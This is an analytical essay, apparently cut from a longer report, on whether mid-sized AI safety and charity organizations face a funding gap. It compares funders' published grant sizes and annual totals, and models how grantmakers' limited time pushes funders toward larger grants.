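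The best fit for India in 2011 was k = 1.39. At that value, firms with more than nine workers should employ 9^(−0.39) of the workforce, or 42.4%, and firms with more than 49 should employ 49^(−0.39), or 21.9%. That leaves 20.5% for firms with 10 to 49 workers, which actually employed 12.1%. The shortfall was about the same in Indonesia but only three percentage points in Mexico. When Tybout used other data and redefined the middle as firms with 50 to 200 workers, India's shortfall shrank to about three points, and the middle's share in China in 2004 was 15 points higher than the curve predicted.

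Tybout's definition is better, since a thing can be missing only by comparison with what someone expected to find, but that expectation is its weak point. The same curve underestimates the American middle by 13 points, so it may not describe a healthy economy well, and Tybout admits that the assumption is restrictive. Anyone looking for a gap in the sizes of AI safety grants would also have to choose a benchmark. Neither method can show that sound firms asked for money and were refused, which the lenders' version of the missing middle implies.

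### Charities in their second to fifth years

Charities have no investors waiting for a 10% return, so the main explanation for the pioneer gap doesn't apply to them, but some of their backers still report a mid-stage funding gap. Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme run by the nonprofit Ambitious Impact, researches promising ideas, mostly in global health and animal welfare, and trains founders to build charities around them. Its *Tips for people considering starting new incubators* lists mid-stage funding first among the factors that limit the number of great new charities.

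A typical charity in this account needs about $150,000 for its first year, $250,000 for its second and $400,000 for its third. Years two to five cost about $2 million in total, or $500,000 a year on average, which is within the mid-stage range for AI safety organizations. Charity Entrepreneurship finds first-year funding much easier to raise than the funding for later years. Governments rarely consider projects so young, and most big institutional funders want larger ones.

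Its explanation for the difference is that the same donors pay for both stages, and the first is cheap enough for them to cover. Seed funding for ten new charities a year costs $1.5 million annually. If all ten survived, there would always be four yearly batches between their second and fifth years, and together they would need $20 million a year. Money can therefore run short in the middle even if no donor objects to funding charities of that size. After the fifth year, fewer charities are left, and those that now lead their field have more funders to ask.

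How much the shortage matters depends on how many of the charities deserve to grow. Charity Entrepreneurship believes that the top fifth of its founders produce most of the impact, and that its selection process predicts fairly accurately who they will be. Funding only two charities out of ten would cost $4 million a year and leave the other eight short of money, which might be the right choice. Founders Pledge's *Seed funding nonprofits* also argues for restraint, because money for a growing charity would often have gone to other good work, and the new charity has to be better than whatever it displaces.

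Charity Entrepreneurship offers two examples of the gap. D-Prize, which gives new organizations seed grants of $20,000, has consistently found that these organizations struggle most in the mid-stage years, especially if they have few contacts in cities such as London and San Francisco. In mental health, Charity Entrepreneurship had several promising ideas, people who wanted to start charities, and donors who would probably pay for the first round. It wasn't confident that anyone would pay for the second. It helped set up a group of donors for the field but still expected trouble. D-Prize's experience is the better evidence, because the mental health example was mostly a forecast.

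When Joey Savoie, a co-founder of Ambitious Impact, posted the argument on a forum, a reader replied that they knew of no fund for mid-stage global health charities, so small donors had no obvious way to help. Charity Entrepreneurship has put more effort into larger donors. In another post, read on the podcast The Nonlinear Library, it said that it typically aimed its funding circles at the mid-stage. It also hoped to create new donors by training people to start companies and give away half of what they made from selling them. That programme produced 24 startups, but Baas, T.K. and Ambitious Impact (2026) announced in *AIM's Founding to Give Program* that they would not run another round for now.

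### How the incubated charities fared

The first year looks well funded. About 85% of participants in Ambitious Impact's programme get money for it, according to *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (Coefficient Giving, 2026), an interview with Samantha Kagel, who now runs the organization. The four charities in *Announcing four new charities!* (Ambitious Impact, 2025) raised $696,000 in total, an average of $174,000 each.

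About a quarter of the charities close within two years. Kagel thinks perhaps more should, because a charity with mediocre results ties up people and money that could do more elsewhere. She attributes the failures to ideas that didn't work and to teams that carried them out poorly, often because the co-founders fell out. The Maternal Health Initiative, for example, closed after its own data showed that the research behind its idea was shaky. Kagel doesn't mention charities that were doing well but ran out of money. This counts somewhat against the mid-stage argument, although a two-year closure rate covers only the start of the period in question. Ambitious Impact doesn't report how many charities with good early results failed to raise their budgets in years three to five, which would be the most useful figure.

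These charities also have advantages over others. In *AMA with Ambitious Impact's Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie*, Savoie estimated in 2025 that about a third of them become leaders in their field, compared with about a tenth of charities from other founders and incubators in the same movement. He thought the difference was partly earned and partly due to reputation, because some funders preferred his charities to identical ones from elsewhere. A founder without that reputation might find the middle years harder than these figures suggest. However, Savoie also said that charities worry far too much about funding and far too little about talent.

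Some of the mental health charities avoided the outcome that Charity Entrepreneurship feared. Its *Impact Review* has updates from two that started in 2022. Vida Plena, which runs group therapy in Ecuador, treated about 700 people in 2024 and planned to treat 1,500 in 2025. Kaya Guides, which treats depression in India through WhatsApp, was aiming for 15,000 people a year by the end of 2026. The charities wrote these updates themselves, and any that had closed would not have sent one.

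### Gaps by cause and size

Savoie has also argued for assessing funding by cause and size of organization, including how many funders with independent views are active at each size. He thinks it makes little sense to ask whether a whole field is short of money. A cause can have plenty of money overall but none for a charity that needs $500,000, or the only possible funder at that size may dislike the charity's approach.

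Savoie's main example is GiveWell, which researches and recommends global health charities. It typically looks for organizations that can soon use large sums, perhaps $10 million a year or more. Examining ten charities that can each use $1 million would take about ten times as much work as examining one that can use $10 million. He thinks this policy is sensible for GiveWell, but donors may assume that a good charity would already be on GiveWell's list, when GiveWell may have passed over it because it was too small.

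GiveWell's criteria for grants are less restrictive than those for its list of top charities. It gave nearly $2 million to Ansh, a young charity from Charity Entrepreneurship's incubator. Ansh trains Indian hospital staff to care for premature babies through skin-to-skin contact. The grant was almost exactly the amount Charity Entrepreneurship thinks a charity needs for its second to fifth years. Taimaka, which treats malnourished children in Nigeria, also received a GiveWell grant to expand. GiveWell evidently funds some organizations long before they can absorb $10 million a year, though these two grants don't show how many similar charities it turned down.

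Animal welfare has much less money than global poverty, yet Savoie thought animal charities had an easier time growing. The Animal Welfare Fund supported small groups until they were big enough for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to consider. The largest charities that Savoie's programme started were in global poverty, but far more of the poverty charities struggled in their early years, including some that later grew large.

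Savoie presented his ratings of each cause as estimates and expected them to be far from perfect. A little over half a dozen people, mostly funders and heads of charities, checked them and suggested changes. Some readers thought he had badly underestimated the money available for preventing pandemics. Still, the animal welfare example suggests that anyone can look for a gap in another field by checking whether the largest grants from small funders reach the smallest grants that big funders are willing to make.

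## What size of grant each AI safety funder makes

The largest grants from small AI safety funders overlap in size with the smallest that the main foundation prefers to make. The Transformative AI Fund occasionally gives $300,000, and Coefficient Giving prefers to start new grantees at $200,000 a year or more. Comparing only the amounts would miss the gap, because many mid-sized grants go only to universities, to founders of brand-new organizations or to work on one subject, and others go only to groups that a funder has already noticed.

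### Published limits

Few funders publish a firm minimum or maximum grant size. More often they give a typical range for one call for proposals, and that range lapses when the call closes. The terms below come mainly from Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's instructions to applicants, and *Funding* (2026), a directory of AI safety funders. The rest come from Manifund, as of November 2026. A dash means these sources give no figure.

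| Funder or programme | Published grant size | Who can apply | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | First grants typically $200,000–$2 million a year for 1–2 years; no maximum | Anyone (closed January 2026) | About six weeks, then an investigation |
| Coefficient Giving, capacity building | — | Training programmes, events, media and similar work | Within three months |
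| Coefficient Giving, Project Tailwind | $200,000 to more than $200 million | Founders of new AI safety organizations | — |
| SFF, main round | — | Charities, projects with a fiscal sponsor, companies | Six to eight months |
| SFF, Speculation Grants | — | Same form as the main round | Money usually arrives within a month of approval |
| Astralis and Macroscopic, middle powers | Mostly $100,000–$2 million | Researchers, writers and others working on the subject (closed October 2026) | Within eight weeks |
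| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | Up to $5 million | Mainly academics (closed May 2026) | No awards announced by November |
| Schmidt Sciences, interpretability | $300,000–$1 million | Mainly academics (closed May 2026) | No awards announced by November |
| AI Forge (US government) | About $1.5 million for one year | US universities | — |
| Halcyon Futures (an incubator) | Up to $3 million for a new nonprofit | By email | — |
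| Transformative AI Fund | Typically $10,000–$150,000, rarely above $300,000 | Individuals, new organizations, existing ones with new projects | Six to eight weeks |
| BlueDot Impact, Seed Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | New projects and organizations | About four weeks |
| Falcon Fund (on Manifund) | Mainly $25,000–$150,000 | Anyone who posts a public proposal | About a week |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (Germany) | — | Individuals and early-stage organizations | First reply within 21 days |

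Coefficient, the field's largest funder, was inviting applications for first governance grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year. That covers most of the budget range of mid-stage organizations, where funding is supposed to be hard to get. Coefficient wanted other funders to take projects costing less than $200,000 a year, but would still consider them if those funders had said no. Across all its AI work, its grants have ranged from $12,000 to $160 million.

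Some of Coefficient's past grants were also mid-sized. It gave $200,000 to the AI Standards Lab, which works on AI standards and risk management, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Standards Lab*, a copy of the grant record. In January 2025 it gave about $1.04 million to ARENA, which trains engineers for safety research, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. ARENA had already received a grant in July 2024, so Coefficient does sometimes fund a modest programme more than once.

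The governance call is now closed, and Coefficient has moved staff time from reading those applications to finding gaps in the field. It may open more governance calls but hasn't decided when. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) is still open, and its smallest tier also runs from $200,000 to $2 million, but it is for people starting something new, and Marram, the hypothetical testing group with eight staff, already exists.

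Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are missing from the table because Manifund gives no grant sizes for either. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity and cybersecurity, but by November it had not published a list of them. Manifund says that Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, makes grants of $100,000 to $15 million. When a funder publishes no range, outsiders can only infer one from its past grants, which don't show what it would refuse.

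The British government mainly funds research. Its AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million with backers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences. In March 2026 the institute was not taking applications, according to *Funding*, while ARIA, the government agency for ambitious research and development, was taking them continuously. A technical group might get money from either, but a training programme or a policy group would have a harder time.

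### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The biggest change in small grants in 2026 was the closure of the LTFF, whose stated range was $5,000 to $200,000. EA Funds reports that the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million. The average grant was therefore about $43,000. Many organizations got their first funding from it.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was making far fewer grants before it closed. Through 2024 it gave $5 million to $6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants, according to Manifund, but in 2025 it gave only $1.2 million in 20 grants. The outgoing managers partly blamed the closure on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects. The fund had about $3.7 million left. About $2.8 million of that is for existing applicants, mostly through a new pooled grant round called Lightcone Commons. The other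 $0.9 million went to the Transformative AI Fund, which is trying to raise several times that amount.

The new fund's usual range is slightly narrower than the LTFF's, but the purpose of the money is a bigger obstacle for a group like Marram. EA Funds offers it to existing organizations that are starting new projects, so a team that wants to continue work that is already succeeding doesn't fit, even if it needs only $100,000. As of November, EA Funds' public database listed none of the new fund's grants, but it didn't yet list grants from any EA Funds fund for that quarter.

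BlueDot Impact, a training organization, has taken over some of this early-stage grantmaking. By November 2026 it had made 1,181 "rapid" grants worth $3.5 million, or about $3,000 each, and 95 grants worth $5.7 million to people changing careers, or about $59,000 each. It made nearly all of them in 2026. The LTFF's slowdown in 2025 probably means fewer young organizations looking for a second grant in 2026, but BlueDot's grants may produce more of them in 2027 or 2028. A shortage of mid-stage funding could then grow simply because early funding had become easier to get, as in Ford's model of technology finance.

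### Average and typical grants

Manifund's totals give a rough idea of what each funder usually gives. Some of the totals are estimates, and some money appears twice, for example when Coefficient funds BlueDot and BlueDot makes its own grants.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Average grant | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 232 | $1.76 million | $1 billion |
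| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | — | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | — | — | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | — | — | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | — | — | — | $100 million |
| SFF | $34 million | 88 | $390,000 | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0 | — | $45 million |
| AISTOF (a pooled fund for urgent work) | About $15 million | — | — | $40 million |
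| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 | $20 million |
| BlueDot Impact | Almost $0 | 27 since 2024 | — | $11 million |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | — | — | — | About $10 million |
| Manifund | $5.9 million | 144 projects | $41,000 | $8 million |
| LTFF, then Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | 20 | $58,000 | $4 million |

Manifund's average grant size depends on what counts as one grant. The 144 grants counted here are distinct projects, and several donors may have funded the same project. With an earlier count of 234 grants, the average would be about $26,000.

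A few very large grants can pull a funder's average far above what most of its grantees get, so Coefficient's average grant of $1.76 million doesn't mean that asking for $500,000 is pointless. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, made eight grants in 2025 totaling $7.08 million, an average of $885,000. The three largest were $2.3 million, $1.95 million and $1 million. The other five were between $129,000 and $550,000, so the median was no more than $550,000.

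Coefficient's grants vary far more than that, so its median is probably a much smaller fraction of its average. Manifund's total and count are enough for a rough estimate if the sizes follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. This is a common pattern for sums of money. With σ as the standard deviation of those logarithms:

median = average × e^(−σ²/2)

The larger σ is, the more the sizes differ and the further the median falls below the average. About two-thirds of grants lie within a factor of e^σ of the median. With an average of $1.76 million, three values of σ give these results:

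| σ | Two-thirds of grants within this factor of the median | Median grant | Share under $200,000 | Share from $200,000 to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | $1.07 million | 5% | 43% |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | $570,000 | 24% | 40% |
| 2 | 7.4 | $240,000 | 46% | 30% |

The top row is unlikely because a few hundred grants that varied so little would almost never range from $12,000 to $160 million. In the other two rows, the median is between about $240,000 and $570,000, and 30% to 40% of grants are between $200,000 and $1 million. These estimates are based on the total amount and number of Coefficient's grants, not on the individual grants, which may cluster at round numbers or just above $200,000. Still, the share of grants between $200,000 and $1 million changes much less between the two rows than the median does. If the estimate is roughly right, Coefficient made 70 to 90 grants of that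 size in 2025, probably more than SFF did.

Many of these grants last more than one year, so their yearly amounts are smaller than their totals. If the average Coefficient grant ran for two years, it would pay $880,000 a year, slightly less than Marram spends each year.

In 2026, SFF's main round recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, an average of about $549,000, up from $390,000 the year before. Schmidt Sciences' awards average $370,000 but vary widely. Ohio State has several, and its *Event Recap* mentions one of $500,000 for AI safety research and another of $92,364 for work on the safety of language models. Longview had directed more than $50 million to more than 50 projects by late 2025, so its average was probably near $1 million, though that includes work on nuclear weapons.

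### What a mid-stage organization can apply for

In late 2026, a new project seeking up to about $200,000 has several funders to choose from. It can apply to the Transformative AI Fund, BlueDot or the Falcon Fund at any time and expect an answer within about two months, although the Transformative AI Fund warns of longer waits than usual. Fewer funders make grants above $3 million, and an organization mostly has to wait for them to take an interest, but they have a great deal of money.

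Marram, which spends $80,000 a month, has fewer options for grants between $200,000 and $3 million than the number of programmes suggests. It isn't part of a university, so it is ineligible for AI Forge and probably a weak candidate at Schmidt, which concentrates on academic research. Schmidt also has no AI safety call open. Marram couldn't have used the roughly $10 million from Astralis and Macroscopic, which was for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. Halcyon's $3 million is for new nonprofits, and Coefficient's call for capacity building would suit Marram only if it also ran courses or something similar.

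Several AI companies and foundations created the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with more than $10 million. The fund has made two rounds of grants and reserves its remaining money for "narrowly-scoped research projects" (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund*). Marram could get money for one urgent experiment but would need another source for everything else.

That leaves SFF, Lightcone Commons and perhaps the GTR AI Safety Fund, if it considers a group of eight early-stage. GTR is new, with €50 million to spend over three to seven years, and outsiders can't yet tell what size of grant it prefers. Lightcone Commons expected to give about $45 million in its first round but had published no list of grantees by November. Manifold Markets, a prediction market company, has announced a $275,000 award from Lightcone Commons, so at least one award was in the range Marram needs.

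SFF has the clearest record of making grants of this size, and it accepts charities in most countries, but its timetable is a problem. Applications for the 2026 main round closed on April 22, and SFF announced its recommendations on September 30, with payment to follow. If Marram had applied on the last day with six months of money in the bank, it would have learned the result about three weeks before the money ran out. If it had missed the deadline, it would have had to wait for the next round, probably in 2027.

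Speculation Grants exist partly for such cases. SFF considers requests for them all year, and an applicant needs one to be sure of a place in a main round. About 40 people can approve them, each from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. One approver's entire budget would cover about half a year of Marram's expenses, so a Speculation Grant is more likely to keep Marram open for a while than to fund its growth.

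Organizations of this size also find general support harder to get than project money. In the governance call, Coefficient Giving set a higher standard for general support because an organization's whole plan takes more work to assess than one project. It looked for a proven record and for plans close to what the organization had already done well, and it told applicants with different plans to seek a project grant instead. This is sensible for a funder, but many mid-stage organizations want money to do something they have never done, such as entering a new country or building a second team. Organizations that have already grown are best placed to get general support. In 2025, for example, Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years.

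Only a few funders offer mid-sized grants to groups like Marram. In 2026, a university laboratory with the same idea could have applied to several more, as could two researchers about to leave an AI company.

### Where the new money is going

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. If it commits $1 billion to this work in 2026, that will roughly match its giving to all causes in 2025, which was over $1 billion according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

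The other large funders are growing too. Manifund's figures for all the funders in the table add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, more than three times as much. The 2026 total is uncertain because Longview's $200 million comes from hiring materials that it has since taken down, the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's own estimate, and Macroscopic's $100 million includes animal welfare and other causes. Coefficient's commitments also cover several years of spending by grantees. Even after generous deductions for these problems, funding has at least doubled.

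Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). That projection covers every cause, and AI safety would get only part of the money. Anthropic has since gone public (Chen, 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). Chen also suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, who together funded SFF's 2026 main round, have much of their wealth tied up in AI. A crash in AI shares could therefore reduce SFF's and Coefficient's grants at the same time, leaving mid-stage organizations with few other funders.

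Nobody has published a breakdown of the new money by grant size. Sorting the funders by the grants they usually make gives a crude substitute:

| Group of funders | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis | $499 million, without Astralis | $1.65 billion | 89% |
| SFF, Lightcone Commons, AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences | $60 million | $169 million | 9% |
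| BlueDot, Manifund, LTFF and its successor | $7 million | $23 million | 1% |

Most known grants from funders in the middle row are between about $100,000 and $1 million, and grants from those in the bottom row are usually under $200,000. Each group is giving roughly three times as much as in 2025, so the biggest funders are not the only ones giving more. An organization that needs $500,000 probably has more potential funding than a year ago, though it also has more competitors.

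Coefficient, in the top row, could change that conclusion because it makes grants of almost every size and provides most of the money. Its largest grants have clearly grown. Most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The grants to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch, plus $10 million to start an institute for mathematicians, come to $308 million, nearly a third of the year's expected total.

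Coefficient's public lists for 2026 had 88 grants by November, worth $287 million, compared with 232 grants for all of 2025. The average grant on those lists has risen to $3.3 million, and would be about $5.8 million with the three large grants that Manifund found missing, to Resolution, Redwood and the mathematicians' institute. But the lists run late, and in October 2026 Coefficient was still adding grants to earlier periods. The final count for 2026 could be much higher, so it is too early to conclude that Coefficient has replaced many medium grants with a few huge ones.

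Coefficient could easily afford both. If it spends $1 billion this year, about $690 million remains after the four big grants. That would pay for around 390 more grants at the 2025 average size, well above last year's 232, or fewer than 140 at $5 million each. How many medium grants Coefficient makes therefore depends on how many applicants its grantmakers have time to investigate.

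## How the cost of evaluating grants shapes their size

A grantmaker may need almost as many hours to judge a request for $200,000 as one for $2 million. A funder with plenty of money and few staff therefore has a reason to pass over small requests, even if they would do as much good per dollar as large ones.

### What an investigation involves

Under Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator talks to a possible grantee and writes a short case for senior colleagues. If they like it, the investigator spends one to three months examining the plan, the likely obstacles and what the organization would do with grants of different sizes. The applicant can expect to spend about 20 hours as well. Senior staff then read a longer case and usually decide within two weeks. After that, another team handles the paperwork and an outside foundation runs its own legal checks. Coefficient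 doesn't say how many hours its own staff spend.

Much of the work of evaluating a grant is assessing the people rather than the budget. Investigators check claims with former colleagues, consult experts who may disagree with each other, and try to judge whether the team can do what it promises. 80,000 Hours describes an applicant, based on several real cases, whose last project fell apart because they screamed at their staff, but who has since had anger management training and seems to get along with the new team. Deciding whether to trust this person takes about as long for a $200,000 grant as for a $2 million one.

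Larger grants take longer to evaluate, but not in proportion to their size. Coefficient's complex and multi-year grants usually take four to six months, perhaps two or three times as long as a typical one, but the sum can easily be ten times larger. Administrative work depends even less on size. Jay K, commenting on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), a post by Coefficient's Luke Muehlhauser, pointed out that legal risk and running costs rise with the number of grants, however small they are. Grants to individuals and foreign recipients cost extra to process.

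GiveWell has the same problem in global health, where making a solid case for a small but promising opportunity can be "very time-consuming relative to the size of the grant" (GiveWell, 2022).

### The smallest grant worth judging

A simple model shows how this can set a minimum grant size. It uses four quantities:

- G is the size of the grant.
- a is the number of hours it takes to judge.
- w is what each of those hours is worth in other uses.
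- d is how much more good each dollar would do than in the funder's next best use. If d is 0.5, a dollar granted adds 50 cents' worth of good.

The grant adds dG in extra good and uses up wa in time, so it is worth judging only if dG > wa. Dividing both sides by d gives the smallest worthwhile grant:

G > wa/d

With invented figures of 40 hours, a w of $5,000 an hour and a d of 0.5, evaluating the grant takes $200,000 worth of time, and the minimum grant size is $400,000. This w is far higher than any reasonable hourly salary because it measures the good a grantmaker could have done by spending the hour on another proposal.

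If the funder's money doubles and its staff doesn't grow, it has twice as much money to grant per hour of staff time. In the simplest case, w doubles to $10,000 and the minimum rises to $800,000, even though the applicants haven't changed.

| Grant requested | Extra good | Net gain at $5,000 an hour | Net gain at $10,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $25,000 | −$175,000 | −$375,000 |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | −$100,000 | −$300,000 |
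| $500,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 | −$150,000 |
| $960,000 (a year of Marram's spending) | $480,000 | $280,000 | $80,000 |
| $3 million | $1.5 million | $1.3 million | $1.1 million |

The model assumes that every grant takes the same time, which isn't quite true. Suppose an investigator needs 40 hours plus another 20 for each million dollars requested, so that a $10 million grant takes 240 hours. The minimum grant is then $500,000 at the lower hourly value and $1.3 million at the higher one. The extra hours make the minimum more sensitive to a shortage of staff, but the smallest grants are still the ones that drop out.

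### How a minimum becomes a gap in the middle

On its own, the cost of evaluation creates a shortage of the smallest grants. The shortage moves to mid-sized grants only if other funders specialize in small grants and stop below the large funder's minimum. A small fund has much less money to give away, so an hour of its time might be worth $1,000. If it spends five hours on each application and d is still 0.5, its minimum is $10,000. If it never gives more than $200,000, neither funder will make grants between $200,000 and $400,000. Once the large funder's minimum rises to $800,000, the uncovered range is three times as wide.

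Small funds have good reasons to keep their grants small. A $400,000 grant would have been a tenth of what Manifund expected the LTFF and its successor to give in 2026. Five hours of evaluation may also be enough to risk $30,000 on a stranger, but not $300,000. Small funds also have little time to spare. Bergal (2023) writes in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that in June 2020 the LTFF had five managers and received about 150 applications a year. In the year to March 2023, it received 878 applications and funded 263, with an average grant of $34,600.

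The real funders' published limits overlap, so any gap of this kind would have to come from their actual practice. It would also cover less of the mid-stage range than it first appears to, because the model uses the size of the whole grant. An organization that spends $400,000 a year can request two years' funding and reach $800,000. Marram exceeds the minimum with a one-year request. An organization with a $2 million budget easily exceeds it too. If such an organization can't raise money, the cost of evaluation is probably not the reason, unless grantmakers' time has become far scarcer than these figures assume.

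### How scarce grantmakers' time is

Julian Hazell estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that the equivalent of about 30 to 60 full-time workers worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient after two and a half years as a grantmaker, described the number as a low-confidence guess that took 20 minutes. Adding programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs would bring it to perhaps 70 to 90.

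Even this rough guess makes it possible to calculate a minimum grant size without inventing values for w or d. If the grants competing for a grantmaker's time all do equally well per dollar, d cancels out. A grant that takes 40 hours to evaluate is then worth evaluating only if it is larger than the amount the grantmaker would otherwise have granted in that time. Manifund's totals for the main funders were about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Divided among 30 to 60 people, that is $9.5 million to $19 million per person in 2025 and $31 million to $62 million in 2026. At 1,800 working hours a year, the minimum is $210,000 to $420,000 in 2025 and $690,000 to $1.4 million in 2026.

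These figures are probably too high. Grantmakers presumably evaluate the largest and easiest grants first, so an hour spent on a small applicant is worth less than their average hour. The number of grantmakers has also grown. Still, it is fairly clear that the time needed for evaluation favors larger grants, and the low end of the 2025 range is close to Coefficient's preferred minimum of $200,000 a year.

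Hazell also saw the shortage firsthand, as an employee. Proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund regularly got rejected or sat in the queue for too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Hazell was trying to persuade readers to become grantmakers, which is a reason for some caution, but the account describes failures at Hazell's own former workplace. Hazell doesn't say how large the proposals were, so they could have been for $100,000 or $5 million.

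Coefficient Giving came close to stating the model's logic in its AI governance call, when it counted the time evaluators would spend on a project as one of the project's costs.

Coefficient's technical team offers a rough test of what happens when staff numbers grow. Mendel (2025), in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, reported that the team had tripled in a year and had roughly tripled its grantmaking, from $40 million to more than $140 million, with no obvious change in quality. Even then, it had only three grant investigators. If good proposals had been running out, the larger team should have had to fund worse ones. However, the judgment about quality is the team's own, and Coefficient may have hired more people because it had already decided to spend more. Another of its technical grantmakers, Peter Favaloro, had earlier complained of too little staff time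 but also of surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

Some outsiders doubt that grantmakers are in short supply. Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, extrapolated from earlier counts to about 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety, or 28 for every grantmaker if there are 50. At ten people per organization, each grantmaker would have about three grantees, and many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants. A Coefficient grantmaker who posts as "cb" replied that 1,400 was too low and that the ratio was the wrong measure, because much of the job is bringing in people who don't yet work in the field. Abramovitch was unconvinced, and suggested that if money is plentiful, some grantmakers should perhaps leave and do safety work themselves.

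In the same discussion, the blogger Scott Alexander noted that SFF hires people for a month or two to move millions of dollars to organizations that seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient could do it too, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop. He named five organizations, including Apollo, that could each use another $10 million.

Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient likes might still be short of money. The group might want to depend less on Coefficient, or its next project might not be good enough. It might have found new uses for money since a recent grant, and Coefficient doesn't have time to investigate every grantee again every few months. Or it might be waiting its turn. The last two reasons are about staff time, and they apply to a request for $10 million as much as to one for $500,000. A shortage of grantmakers can therefore delay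 money for organizations of every size, while the minimum in the model affects only small ones.

### Active grantmaking and the closed governance call

Active grantmaking means seeking out founders and proposing projects to them, instead of evaluating incoming applications. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), Muehlhauser argued that this approach was necessary because funders don't receive promising applications for most of the things they want done. For example, few people had offered to work on AI policy in neglected countries.

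Coefficient Giving planned to keep its AI governance call open indefinitely, but warned that it might have to pause the call if it ran short of staff. It later closed the call to free staff for active grantmaking, and Muehlhauser said the team would rather have had enough people to do both.

Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications or renewals, according to Muehlhauser, so Coefficient must have thought that the new organizations would do much more good per dollar. Suppose it takes 300 hours to find a founder and plan a new organization, which then receives $2 million with a d of 3. Each hour produces $20,000 worth of extra good. An ordinary application that takes 40 hours and has a d of 0.5 now has to match that, so the minimum size rises to $1.6 million, and Marram's request for $960,000 would no longer be worth reading.

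This decision might be right for the field and still leave a good eight-person group without a funder. Past grantees could go directly to the person who had handled their grant, but a group that Coefficient had never funded lost an obvious way to seek funding.

The best-documented success of this approach began when Jason Gross asked Coefficient for $10,000 to pay for computing in one experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger, and their conversations led to a $1 million grant to Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who went on to found Theorem, a startup that uses mathematical proof to check software. When a request is too small to justify the time needed to evaluate it, grantmakers can thus encourage the applicant to propose something larger. This suits founders with an ambitious plan they hadn't dared to propose, but it does little for a group that needs $300,000 to continue what it already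 does well.

A few good stories don't show how often active grantmaking works. Aaron Scher, another commenter on Muehlhauser's post, expected it to be very difficult and wanted much more evidence before accepting that it justified hiring more grantmakers. Hazell says many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to describe. That may well be true, but outsiders therefore can't judge whether Coefficient gained more than it lost by closing the call.

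### Quicker decisions

Renewals should take less time to evaluate, because the funder already knows the people and can look at what they did with the last grant. Coefficient Giving says a renewal can sometimes be faster and simpler, and it may skip the first stage if the new grant isn't much larger than the old one. If a renewal takes 10 hours instead of 40, the minimum in the original example falls from $400,000 to $100,000. Unfortunately for mid-stage organizations, growth usually means asking for a much larger grant than before, or approaching a large funder for the first time.

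Funders can also let staff approve grants with less research. From 2021 to early 2026, GiveWell gave some staff members budgets for small grants that needed minimal checks, later capped at $250,000 each. This helps small applicants, but if the cap is lower than the smallest grant worth a full investigation, it can leave a gap between the two. In February 2026 GiveWell ended the scheme and gave the leaders of its research teams more authority to approve grants under $1 million, a range that includes many mid-stage requests.

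SFF's main round shows how little time a funder can spend evaluating each proposal. In 2026, each recommender was supposed to spend 30 hours skimming about 200 proposals and forming opinions on at least 50. That allows at most 36 minutes per opinion, even if skimming takes no time. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a recommender reported spending much longer than 30 hours and still not reading a single application in full. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported sometimes spending several times the 30 hours and still feeling very short of time.

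The critical recommender nonetheless thought that SFF's grants probably achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. In the model, a funder that cuts its research from 40 hours to two and halves d to 0.25 has a minimum grant of only $40,000. Quite careless evaluation may therefore serve small and medium applicants better than careful evaluation they never receive. But a quick look may miss projects that would do harm, which would make d negative.

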